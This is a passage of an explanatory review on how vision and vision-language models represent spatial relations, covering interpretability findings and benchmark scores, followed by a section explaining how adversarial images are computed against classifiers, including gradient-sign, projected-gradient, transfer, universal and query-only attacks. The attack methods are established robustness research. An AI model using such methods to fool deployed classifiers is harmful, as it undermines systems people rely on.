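In one of the four attention heads, the term e_c W p_o rose steadily from left to right. That head usually attended more to the object on the right, even when the content terms were higher for the object on the left. Other heads attended more to the object on the left. The class token thus received information about the two objects through different heads, which let it encode their order. The text network similarly came to attend more to the first or second object named in the caption.

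Removing this one term reduced accuracy on new pairs to nearly 50%. The network still recognised which objects were present but could no longer tell their order. The same mechanism appeared with images of 4 by 4 pixels, where the model reached 98% on new pairs. The wording of the captions also mattered. When the training captions used both "left of" and "right of", a text network with one layer failed to learn the relation, but one with two layers succeeded.

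The experiment shows that neither the contrastive objective nor the class token prevents a model from learning spatial relations. It does not explain why the much larger models fail on photographs, where objects vary in size and appearance and the background offers many other clues to the right caption.

### Where models that answer in words keep positions

Assouel and colleagues found that the vision-language model Qwen2-VL uses an object's position to retrieve its features. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Cui, Prakash and colleagues investigated where this position signal comes from. They tested five models, including Qwen2-VL, on images of three objects in a row or column, asking for the colour, shape or name of the object next to a given one.

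Linear probes trained on the vectors that the image encoder passes to the language model identified almost perfectly whether an object came first, second or third, using the patches that contained it. The probes also labelled empty background consistently. For objects in a row, they labelled the vertical strip of background above and below the left-hand object "first", the next strip "second", and so on across the picture.

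The model uses these background strips. In pictures of coloured squares, Cui and colleagues swapped the vectors of the left and right positions with vectors from another picture, chosen so that the colours stayed the same. Swapping only the patches containing squares did not reliably change the answer, but when the swap included the background strips, the model named the square on the opposite side. Information about the order of the objects therefore comes mainly from the image encoder, which stores much of it outside the objects.

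The language model can partly reconstruct the squares' order without the encoder's position signal. The researchers removed this signal by taking each square's vectors from a picture of that square alone in the centre, and the background vectors from an empty picture. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Swapping only the squares' vectors in the language model's middle layers then did change the answer, so those layers had formed their own order.

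Strengthening the encoder's position signal corrected many mistakes on COCO photographs. Cui and colleagues added the directions found by their probes to every patch vector, without telling the model where the objects were. Accuracy rose from 53% to 72% for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL with 2 billion. They chose the strength separately for each picture, which inflates these figures, but random directions with the strength chosen the same way reached only 57% and 65%. Many of the original errors must therefore have come from a position signal that was present but too weak.

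### Which object the question is about

To answer a question about left and right, a model must identify which object it is being asked to locate, as well as where both objects are. "Is the cup to the left or right of the bowl?" and "Is the bowl to the left or right of the cup?" have opposite answers for the same picture. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) call the object to be located the target and the other the reference. They tested ten vision-language models with pairs of questions that reversed these roles, and with pairs of pictures that exchanged the objects.

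Five models answered every question about simple drawings correctly, including the reversed ones. Others were less consistent. On What's Up, a version of LLaVA-1.6 answered 88.9% of single questions correctly. It answered both versions correctly 81.0% of the time when the roles were reversed and 78.3% when the objects were exchanged. Two unrelated answers, each with an 88.9% chance of being right, would both be right about 79% of the time. If the two versions were equally hard, success on one barely predicted success on the other, which would be unexpected in a model that had worked out the relation.

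Song and colleagues traced how three models judge the relative position of two objects. Information about an object's location moves from the image patches to the words that name the object in the question, mostly in the middle layers, and then to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Swapping the location information between the two object names at the most effective layer reversed the answer in 75% to 94% of cases, depending on the model.

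The same words also carry information about whether an object is the target or the reference. For each object, the researchers subtracted its vector when it was the reference from its vector when it was the target, then averaged the differences over many questions and two word orders. This gave one direction in the model's internal space that represents the role. Weakening this direction lowered the model's preference for the right answer, most strongly in the early to middle layers.

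Strengthening the role signal helped a little. With photographs from What's Up, the share of role-reversed pairs that a model got entirely right rose from 70.6% to 73.9% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 69.1% to 72.3% for Pixtral. InternVL3.5, already at 96.1%, reached 96.6%. The gains were larger, up to 8.8 percentage points, when Pixtral's language model received a written description instead of the picture. A weak role signal accounts for some mistakes about pictures, but the small gains suggest that most have other causes.

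One of these causes is the set of answer options. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some reliably chose the right answer between "left" and "right" but switched to "behind" when that word was added as a third option. The researchers selected 55 extreme cases, in which a model was always right with two options and lost at least 80 percentage points of accuracy with three. They counted a model's answer for a picture as correct only if the model was right for every order of the options.

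In these cases, the models still represented the right relation. A linear probe recovered it from their internal vectors with 99.8% accuracy, even when the models gave the wrong answer. The probe failed when a blank image replaced the picture. The extra word did not redirect the models' attention within the picture, but its meaning affected their accuracy. Adding a spatial word lowered accuracy by 97.8 points on average, while adding "quartz", "violin" or "lantern" lowered it by 16.7.

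Ma and colleagues then used synthetic pictures of a single pair of objects to train only the language model to prefer the right answers, leaving the image encoder unchanged. With four options and the same strict scoring, accuracy rose by up to 68.0 points on What's Up and 20.1 points on VSR.

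## Built-in comparison, scale, and what current models score on relations

To improve models' judgements about relations, some researchers have designed networks in which comparing objects is a fixed step. Others have trained larger general models, which have to learn comparison from their training. Both approaches have raised scores, but on tests with very different tasks.

### A network that compares every pair

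The best-known design of the first kind is the relation network, which Santoro, Raposo and colleagues introduced in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (2017). A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of cells. Let o_i be the list of numbers for cell i, with the cell's coordinates attached. The relation network then computes

answer = f( Σ g(o_i, o_j) ), summed over all pairs i, j

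where g and f are small ordinary networks. The network g examines one pair of cells at a time and produces a list of numbers. The module adds these lists together, and f turns the total into an answer. When the task is to answer a question about the picture, g also receives an embedding of the question. An 8 by 8 grid has 64 cells, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs, counting each cell's pairing with itself.

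Every pair passes through the same g, so a comparison the network learns for two places in the picture applies to any other two. Subtraction templates would need a separate set of filters for each displacement. The order within a pair also matters, since g(cup, bowl) can differ from g(bowl, cup), as "left of" requires.

Santoro and colleagues tested the design on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. One type of question is whether two objects have the same colour. The relation network answered 95.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the best earlier network and 92.6% for people.

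The design scales poorly, since doubling each side of the grid to 16 cells multiplies the number of pairs by 16, to 65,536. It also gives g only two cells at once, so f must derive any relation among three objects, such as "between", from the sum. Finally, the network treats each grid cell as an object, but a cell may hold half an object or parts of two. This may be why a relation network had trouble with Kim and colleagues' sameness test.

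CLEVR was also too easy a test of relational vision. It has three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, on a plain background, and only four spatial relations. Kamali, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *SATURN*, compared 18 tests of spatial reasoning and credited CLEVR with controlling how many relations a question chains together, which most of the others don't do. But each CLEVR question concerns a single image, and "left" always means left from the camera's position. Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, point out that models had scored near the maximum on CLEVR for years while struggling with photographs.

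The idea of comparing all pairs has lasted longer than the test. Attention layers also work on every pair of vectors, so today's general models have a form of pairwise comparison built in.

### Finding objects first, or passing on only comparisons

Slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues described in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), tackles the problem of cells that don't match objects. The network starts with a small set of random vectors called slots. In each of a few rounds, every place in the picture divides its attention among the slots, in shares that add up to 1, so the slots compete for it. Each slot then updates based on the attention it received from each place. The network learns to redraw the picture from the slots, which encourages it to give each object its own slot. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, its grouping of pixels scored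 98.8% for agreement with the true objects, where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, without any object labels in training. The method did much worse on photographs, where objects have varied textures. Later versions improved on this by reconstructing the features of a pretrained network instead of raw pixels. In 2025, Rubinstein and colleagues argued in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that general segmentation models, trained to outline objects, now separate them better than slots do.

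The relational bottleneck addresses the next step, comparing the objects. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) gave this name to designs in which later layers receive only the results of comparisons, not the objects' own features. In the simplest version, the network computes a vector v_i for each object and passes on only the products v_i · v_j. A pair of identical red squares and a pair of identical blue circles then produce similar inputs to the later layers, so a rule learned from one pair carries over to the other. An early network of this type, by Webb, Sinha and Cohen, judged sameness almost perfectly for characters absent from its training, even when it was trained on only a few of a set of 100. However, each character came in a separate image, so the network did not have to find the objects. In 2024, Puebla and Bowers used tasks from animal research to test several networks that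 separate objects before relating them. The networks often separated the objects even in unfamiliar pictures, and they generalised better than ResNet-50 on the simpler tasks but still struggled with the harder ones.

Meanwhile, pretraining had produced a similar comparison, without any special design, in the CLIP transformer that Lepori and colleagues examined, but it works only for familiar kinds of colour and shape. The main advantage a bottleneck still has over a large pretrained model is its generality, because a product of vectors works for any vectors.

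### Relations as the camera shows them

General models first became good at relations that anyone can see directly in the picture. Hoehing and colleagues photographed everyday scenes in pairs that differ only in arrangement, such as a chair to the left of a table and a table to the left of a chair. For each pair, a model must choose the caption that fits each photograph and the photograph that fits each caption, and it scores only if all four answers are right. All positions are relative to the camera.

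| | All four answers right |
|---|---|
| People | 95% |
| o4-mini | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 19% |

Hoehing and colleagues put chance at 17% and conclude that models without reasoning perform no better than guessing. That figure suits models such as CLIP, which score every combination of image and caption. A model that guesses four separate answers would get them all right only 6.25% of the time, so GPT-4o did better than guessing on the arrangements. But o4-mini, released less than a year later, scored far higher.

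As of late 2026, the strongest models correctly answer nearly all simple questions of this sort. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some in text alone and some with a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

The test also measures how consistently a model answers correctly. The questions come in 136 families, each with four close variants of one problem, and every model answered every question six times. The consistency score is the probability that, when four of the six runs are drawn at random for each variant, all 16 answers are right. A single error among the 24 runs in a family lowers a model's score for that family from 1 to 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four runs from six avoid it. The five best models averaged 85.8%.

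GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was wrong 2.2% of the time. If those errors had fallen at random, it would have gotten all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. Its actual consistency score was 92.4%, because it fails the same few questions almost every time and consistently answers the rest correctly.

According to Kelly and colleagues, errors in visual perception account for 73% of all wrong answers, but that figure covers much more than relations. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounts for 31% of wrong answers and miscounting for 23%, while most of the remaining visual errors involve things like colour and reading. The 73% is also a poor guide to the best models, because the five best produced only about 9% of the wrong answers, while the two weakest produced a third.

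The separate scores for spatial questions are more useful here. The category's 27 families cover where objects are in a scene, how to track an object through a series of moves, and how shapes fit together. A few of its questions have no picture.

| Consistency score | Spatial | Other vision | Mathematics and procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 90.1% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.4% | 77.3% | 97.5% |
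| GPT-6 Astra | 84.0% | 73.9% | 92.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | 62.4% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 73.1% | 69.9% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 33.4% | 30.5% | 70.8% |

For most of these models, spatial questions are harder than mathematics but easier than counting, colour and reading. The margins of error are wide because there are only 27 families. The 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's spatial score, for example, runs from 77.8% to 100%. But the difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor is too large to be due to sampling, and it shows how fast spatial reliability rose within 2026.

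These scores understate how models do on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it at least once. They also kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. People got 90.8% of these original questions right on one try, which is lower than the best models' scores on the full set. Nobody asked people the same question six times, so the test has no human figure for consistency.

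A spatial failure can also depend on the particular image. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of its 108 runs were wrong. The other three variants produced only 11 wrong runs in total. Evidently, most models could judge that relation in general, but something about one image made them fail.

### Relations from another point of view

"Left of the truck" can mean left from the camera's viewpoint or left from the truck driver's. The viewpoint that determines what such words mean is called a frame of reference. Suppose a camera faces north, a truck in front of it faces east, and a car stands north of the truck. The car is behind the truck in the camera's frame, but to the left of the truck in the truck's own frame.

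Kamali and colleagues built a test called 3D FORCE around this difficulty. It contains 3,238 questions about computer-drawn scenes with cars, planes, horses and other objects that have a clear front. In some questions, the model must judge whether a description of the objects' arrangement is true. In others, it must draw a box around an object identified by a chain of up to six relations, each with its own stated frame of reference.

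The best general models were Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all scored about 57.7%, compared with 18.8% for random choice. The comparison does not include people. Every model whose scores Kamali and colleagues break down by viewpoint did best on questions that used only one camera's frame. Qwen3.5-35B dropped from 62% on those questions to 33% on questions that used an object's frame. Questions with longer chains of relations were also harder. When a question asked for a box, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 80% of the time with no relations in the chain and 33% of the time with six.

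Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen3-VL family, versions with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters scored 24.3%, 28.8% and 26.4%, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored 57.8% with only 9 billion. Kamali and colleagues take this as evidence that scale alone is not enough. Most of the gain between generations, however, comes from the questions that require a box. The largest Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5-9B scored almost the same on the yes-or-no questions (73.2% and 74.9%), but 0.7% and 48.3% on the box questions. Since 0.7% is below the 1.5% expected from random choice, the older model probably had trouble specifying boxes as well as judging relations.

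In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested viewpoint and many other things that people infer at a glance. Their 522 questions about photographs and videos include whether a car would fit between two parked ones, what someone standing elsewhere in the scene could see, and why a person has stopped running after a bus. They rejected any question that could be answered from a sharp close-up of the right spot. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, answered 53.6% correctly. On the physical and spatial questions, the scores were 94.9% and 53.6%.

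Two of the spatial categories were especially hard for GPT-6 Astra. It correctly answered 44% of the questions about another viewpoint at its highest reasoning effort, and only 22% of those about what a person or object could reach. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 59% on the reaching questions, so not all models share that weakness. Guo and colleagues also sorted the models' wrong answers by cause. Errors about size and fit made up 56% of the failures on the reaching questions. On the viewpoint questions, the most common errors were about which way something faced (28%), what was in the line of sight (23%), and objects that overlap in the picture but stand at different depths (19%).

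### Relations that nobody has shown

A picture can also fail to show a relation because the relation doesn't exist yet. If a cup stands on a book and someone slides the book to the right, the cup moves too, and its relation to a nearby lamp may change. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict the relations that result from such changes, using 3,862 questions about 182 real rooms scanned in 3D. A program applied each change to the scan and computed the right answer. The models received only photographs from before the change.

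The questions have three levels. At the first, they ask about the room as it is. At the second, one object moves, turns or disappears, along with anything attached to it. At the third, the whole layout rotates. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best of 21 models, scoring 58.0% overall, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for random answers. Its scores on the three levels were about 67%, 45% and 69%.

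Rotating a whole room is easier for models than moving one chair. Li and colleagues suggest that a general grasp of the layout is enough for the rotation. It may also help that directions in an object's own frame stay the same when everything turns together, so a model can answer questions about them from the original layout. Moving a single object changes only some relations, and the model has to work out which ones.

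Even the first level is harder than it sounds, because in 13 of the 16 question types no single photograph shows all the relevant objects. One photograph shows the first group, another shows the second, and further photographs link the two. When Li and colleagues removed the linking photographs, average accuracy on compass-like directions fixed to the room fell from 39.9% to 34.6%. A model may therefore fail because it cannot combine the views, before it has to predict anything.

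### Why the scores are so far apart

The results range from near-human to far below it because the tests make different demands. The table gives the best general model in each.

| Tested by | What the model has to do | Best model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoehing and colleagues | judge relations from the camera's position | o4-mini | 89% | 95% |
| Kelly and colleagues (spatial questions) | be right in all 16 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra | 90.1% | not measured |
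| Kamali and colleagues | chain relations in several frames | Qwen3.5-9B | 57.8% | none given |
| Guo and colleagues (spatial questions) | infer size, reach and other viewpoints | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 94.9% |
| Li and colleagues | join views and predict a change | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 87.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's scores vary widely between tests. It answered 96.8% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try, but only 53.6% of those in Humanity's Sixth Sense. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave it three tries at each of 2,876 questions that people had answered unanimously. It solved 65.6% of them and scored 27.5% on counting. They had removed questions that models already answered well, which lowers every score. Most of their questions concern reading text or charts and other structured pictures rather than relations in a scene.

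The models also differ from row to row. Of these groups, only Kelly and colleagues tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The newest Gemini in the tests of several frames was 3.1 Pro. Its spatial consistency score in Humanity's First Exam was 31.1%, compared with 73.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the questions were selected partly based on its failures. Still, current models would probably score higher on viewpoint and prediction than the table suggests. How much higher is unknown, because progress on visible relations may not carry over to relations that a model has to infer.

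### What more reasoning repairs

Reasoning helps most when a model has already extracted the facts it needs from the picture. Hoehing and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini to draw boxes around the two objects in their left/right photographs. GPT-4o put the boxes in the right arrangement in 91% to 96% of cases, depending on which object the question named first, and o4-mini did so in about 96%. GPT-4o could locate the objects but often failed to draw the conclusion, and when it answered directly, it got all four questions right for only 8% of these pairs. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 44%, and o4-mini, which always reasons before it answers, reached 97%.

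In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues compared each model's consistency at low reasoning effort with its consistency at the highest setting they used. The average gains over 18 models were:

| Kind of question | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 29.7 |
| Tracking positions through moves | 18.7 |
| How shapes fit together | 15.8 |
| Positions of objects in a scene | 13.1 |
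| Reading text in pictures | 5.7 |
| Following arrows and pointers | 2.0 |
| Counting objects | 1.9 |

Questions about relations fall between logic and plain perception, which makes sense because they require both. A small amount of reasoning can improve scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's spatial score rose from 72.3% to 90.1% as its average reasoning across all question types grew from 14 tokens to 204. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's spatial score fell from 42.1% at low effort to 31.1% at high effort.

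On the inferences that Guo and colleagues tested, more reasoning generally raised the overall score, but not the score in every category. GPT-6 Astra did better at maximum effort than at medium effort in 10 of the 11 categories, and scored 22% at both settings on the reaching questions. Its viewpoint score rose from 30% to 44%, while that of Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 46% to 40% as its effort increased. The categories average fewer than 50 questions each, so a small change in one category means little. Li and colleagues found no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning. It helped Qwen3.7-Plus with rotated rooms and harmed it on the other two levels, and it had the opposite effect on the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B.

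Tools that let a model crop and enlarge a picture fix a different set of errors. Guo and colleagues ran four combinations of model and software on 388 of their questions, and failures fell to 759, from 944 when the same models answered in one pass. Missed clues fell from 154 to 110 and errors about size and fit from 137 to 105, but misreadings of the depth of overlapping objects only fell from 102 to 101; enlarging a flat image adds no information about depth. The best combination, GPT-6 Astra working in OpenAI's Codex, scored only 59.3%.

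Supplying the depth directly works much better. When Li and colleagues added a written list of three-dimensional data about the room, accuracy rose by an average of 30.7 percentage points for the commercial models and 10.9 for the open general ones. The commercial models could therefore work out many of the changes once they had the layout, and their main difficulty was reconstructing it from photographs. Giving models a generated image of the room after the change helped far less, partly because image generators deformed or omitted objects.

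### Designed structure around a general model

If models reason well about a layout but reconstruct it badly, one remedy is to divide the work. SATURN, the system that Kamali and colleagues built, uses separate networks to find the objects and estimate their positions and orientations in three dimensions. A language model then writes a short program that combines relations to answer the question. The comparison itself is fixed geometry. For objects at positions x_i and x_j and a frame with orientation R, the system computes

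d = Rᵀ(x_i − x_j)

which expresses the step from object j to object i as someone in that frame would describe it: so far to the right, so far up, so far forward. Changing from the camera's "left" to the truck's "left" only means using a different R. After scaling d to the size of the scene, the system turns the relevant part of it, h, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−h/0.0714))

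An object that is to the left of another by a tenth of the scene's size scores 0.80 for "left of", and one exactly in line with the other scores 0.5. The program combines two relations with "and" by taking the smaller of their scores.

SATURN answered 82.9% of the 3D FORCE questions correctly, about 25 percentage points more than the best general model. Its accuracy also fell less when the frame changed, from 86% with a single camera's frame to 74% with an object's. Its lead is smaller on the yes-or-no questions, where it scored 85.9% and Qwen3.5-35B scored 76.4%, so part of the overall gap again reflects difficulty with drawing boxes. The test also suits SATURN well, because the questions cover exactly the kinds of relation that the system computes.

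The system is more accurate when it keeps relation scores gradual. On the box questions, with the true boxes supplied, it scored 89.6%. When Kamali and colleagues rounded every relation to true or false before combining them, it scored 79.1%, because one slightly wrong position could then permanently rule out the right object.

MindCube, a test made by another group, asks about rooms and objects photographed from several sides. Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model inside SATURN, scored 38.9% on its own. When it received SATURN's estimated layout as text and did its own reasoning, it scored 60.9%. The complete system scored 78.1%, but it took an average of 105 seconds per question, compared with 15 for Qwen3-VL-8B alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, scored highest among the general models in this comparison, at 57.5%.

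Training models specifically for spatial tasks has a weaker record. In tests by Li and colleagues, six models that their makers had trained this way scored 25.7% to 29.1%, close to random. Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on questions from their own generator, using different rooms from those in the test. Its score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, above every general model they had tested. On six spatial tests by other groups, its average rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%, so most of what it had learned was specific to the generator's kind of question.

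SATURN avoids that problem because it was not trained on any of these tests, but it depends on the networks that supply its objects and positions. It scored 95.9% on 3D FORCE when given the true three-dimensional layout instead of its own estimate. Kamali and colleagues traced 46.6% of its failures on MindCube to choosing or locating the wrong objects, 23.7% to errors in position or orientation, and only 6.8% to the program that combined the relations.

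## How an adversarial image is computed

An adversarial image is computed to make one particular network fail, unlike the pictures in the tests of relations, which many networks failed. The attack adjusts the picture while holding the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training.

### The first attack

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, and six colleagues described the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change d that would make a network give an image x a wrong label t of their choosing:

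minimise ‖d‖, provided that the network labels x + d as t and every value of x + d stays between 0 and 1

For a deep network, this problem is too hard to solve exactly, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) explains. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition about the label with a penalty and minimised

c·‖d‖ + loss(x + d, t)

The loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to t, and c determines how much the size of the change counts. An optimisation method called L-BFGS adjusts the pixels step by step, and the attacker tries different values of c to find the smallest change that still makes the network classify the image as t. Each step uses the gradient, which lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. To calculate the gradient, the attacker needs the network's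 weights and uses the same procedure as in training.

The method altered photographs so that AlexNet labelled them "ostrich" regardless of their subject, though they looked unchanged to people. It was slow because each image needed its own long search.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. The attacker fixes the perturbation budget ε in advance and computes

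x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss for the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, plus or minus. Every pixel value therefore moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that this fast gradient sign method was built for speed and doesn't look for the smallest change that works.

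A classifier with three pixels is small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies the pixels by the weights (2, −1, 3), adds a bias of −0.5, and answers "cup" if the score is positive and "bowl" if it is negative. For a picture of a cup with the values (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), the score is

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2

The loss for "cup" rises as the score falls, so the attacker moves each pixel against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.05, the first and third pixels go down and the second goes up, which gives (0.45, 0.65, 0.05):

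2 × 0.45 − 1 × 0.65 + 3 × 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.1

The score has dropped by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3, and the answer is now "bowl". Of the eight ways to shift each of the three pixels up or down by 0.05, only this one makes the score negative.

For a classifier that just adds up weighted pixels, no other change within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten threes from sevens, using digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. Applying this change with a budget of 0.25 raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

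In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a step based on the original picture is only an approximation, but it still worked very well. With a budget of 0.25, a network with several layers misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. That budget is about eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, although people can still read the digits. The best-known example used a much smaller budget. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a step of about one unit on the 0 to 255 scale.

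### Many small steps

A larger single step doesn't necessarily make an attack more effective. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, the error rate on attacked ImageNet photographs stayed between about 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 units.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(k+1) = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇L at x_k) )

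Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge. Suppose a red value starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there because the projection undoes every further increase. If the sign changes along the way, later steps lower the value again, which a single-step method can't do.

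This method might stop at a poor solution, because the loss has many peaks within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by restarting the method from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at very different altered images but reached nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but allowed that rare higher peaks might exist.

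The number of steps matters when someone uses the attack to measure robust accuracy. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks, with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient sign step | 56.1% |
| 7 projected steps | 50.0% |
| 20 projected steps | 45.8% |

Someone who tested this network with the one-step attack alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

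Projected gradient descent was still a standard test in 2026. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded all 20 steps of such attacks on one ordinary network and two trained to resist them. The two resistant networks differed substantially in accuracy under attack, but their losses rose in similar ways. The step at which the answer first became wrong distinguished them better. All three networks had only two convolutional layers and classified 28 by 28 pixel pictures of clothing, so the study doesn't show how well such attacks work on the large image encoders of 2026.

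### Attacking one network through another

An attacker who doesn't have the target network's weights can compute an adversarial image on a different network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the target too. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* already reported that altered images could fool networks of other designs, and even networks trained on a separate part of the data. Random noise of similar size caused far fewer errors.

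Attacks transfer much better between similar networks. Mądry and colleagues attacked their resistant CIFAR-10 network with images computed in seven steps on each of three networks. Its accuracy was 50.0% on images computed on the network itself and 64.2% on images from a second copy, trained the same way from different starting weights. On images from an ordinarily trained version, it was 86.0%, almost the same as without any attack.

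When an adversarial image made for one network also fools another, the attack can't depend only on the accidents of the first network's training run. Networks that learn from similar pictures acquire some of the same weaknesses. But an attacker can't count on an image transferring, and even when it causes an error, the second network may give a different wrong label from the first.

### One change for most images

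The attacks so far compute a new change for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single changes that work on most pictures. Their algorithm starts with a change v of zero and goes through a set of 10,000 training images:

1. Add v to the next image. If the network's label changes, move on.
2. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that would alter the label, and add it to v.
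3. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back.

The algorithm repeats this until v changes the labels of enough images. It needs the network's weights to compute v, but afterwards the attacker only has to add v to a picture.

The team tested six networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs that the algorithm had not used, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The first column of figures gives the share of labels that changed when the team added the perturbation computed for the network being tested, and the second gives the share that changed when it added the perturbation computed for VGG-19.

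| Network | Its own perturbation | VGG-19's perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

These figures count every changed label, including those that were wrong to begin with, so they are not error rates. A single faint pattern changed more than three quarters of each network's labels. Patterns transferred best from VGG-19 to VGG-16, which has nearly the same design. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet category, still changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

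The universal perturbation changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while random noise of the same L2 length, about 4% of the length of an average image, changed 10%. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, and many images must be vulnerable to changes in similar directions. To check this, the team computed the smallest successful change for each of many images and extracted the 100 directions these changes had most in common. A random mixture of those directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images.

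GoogLeNet gave most of the altered images one of a few dominant labels, although the algorithm that altered them was not designed to target those labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels cover large regions of the space of possible images.

### Attacks that see only outputs

An attacker who can submit pictures and read the scores, but can't see the weights, can still estimate a gradient. The attacker finds the loss with one pixel value raised slightly and again with it lowered slightly, then divides the difference between the two losses by the difference between the two pixel values. This takes two queries per value, so estimating one gradient for a photograph with 150,528 values would take 301,056 queries.

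Evolutionary search doesn't use gradients. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), the search keeps the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these pictures, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. The new picture replaces the current best for any class in which it scores higher. The search doesn't start from photographs, and its results don't have to look like anything.

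For every digit, fewer than 50 rounds of evolution produced a picture of static that a network trained on MNIST identified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59%, though pictures for 45 classes reached 99% or more. The search worked better when it evolved formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour, which tend to produce regular patterns. The median then reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

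Many of these patterns contain some feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball", often repeated many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell. They argue that a network that had learned the overall structure of objects would be less confident about a picture with many extra copies of one part. This resembles the BagNets' behavior, where every additional wheel is more evidence for "bike", but the drops in AlexNet's confidence were small.

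These pictures have no correct label for the network to miss, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense defined earlier. They show that a classifier can assign a high probability to a picture that resembles nothing in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the classifier learning only the boundaries between classes. A picture far from every boundary can get a confident label even if it is also far from every photograph of that class.

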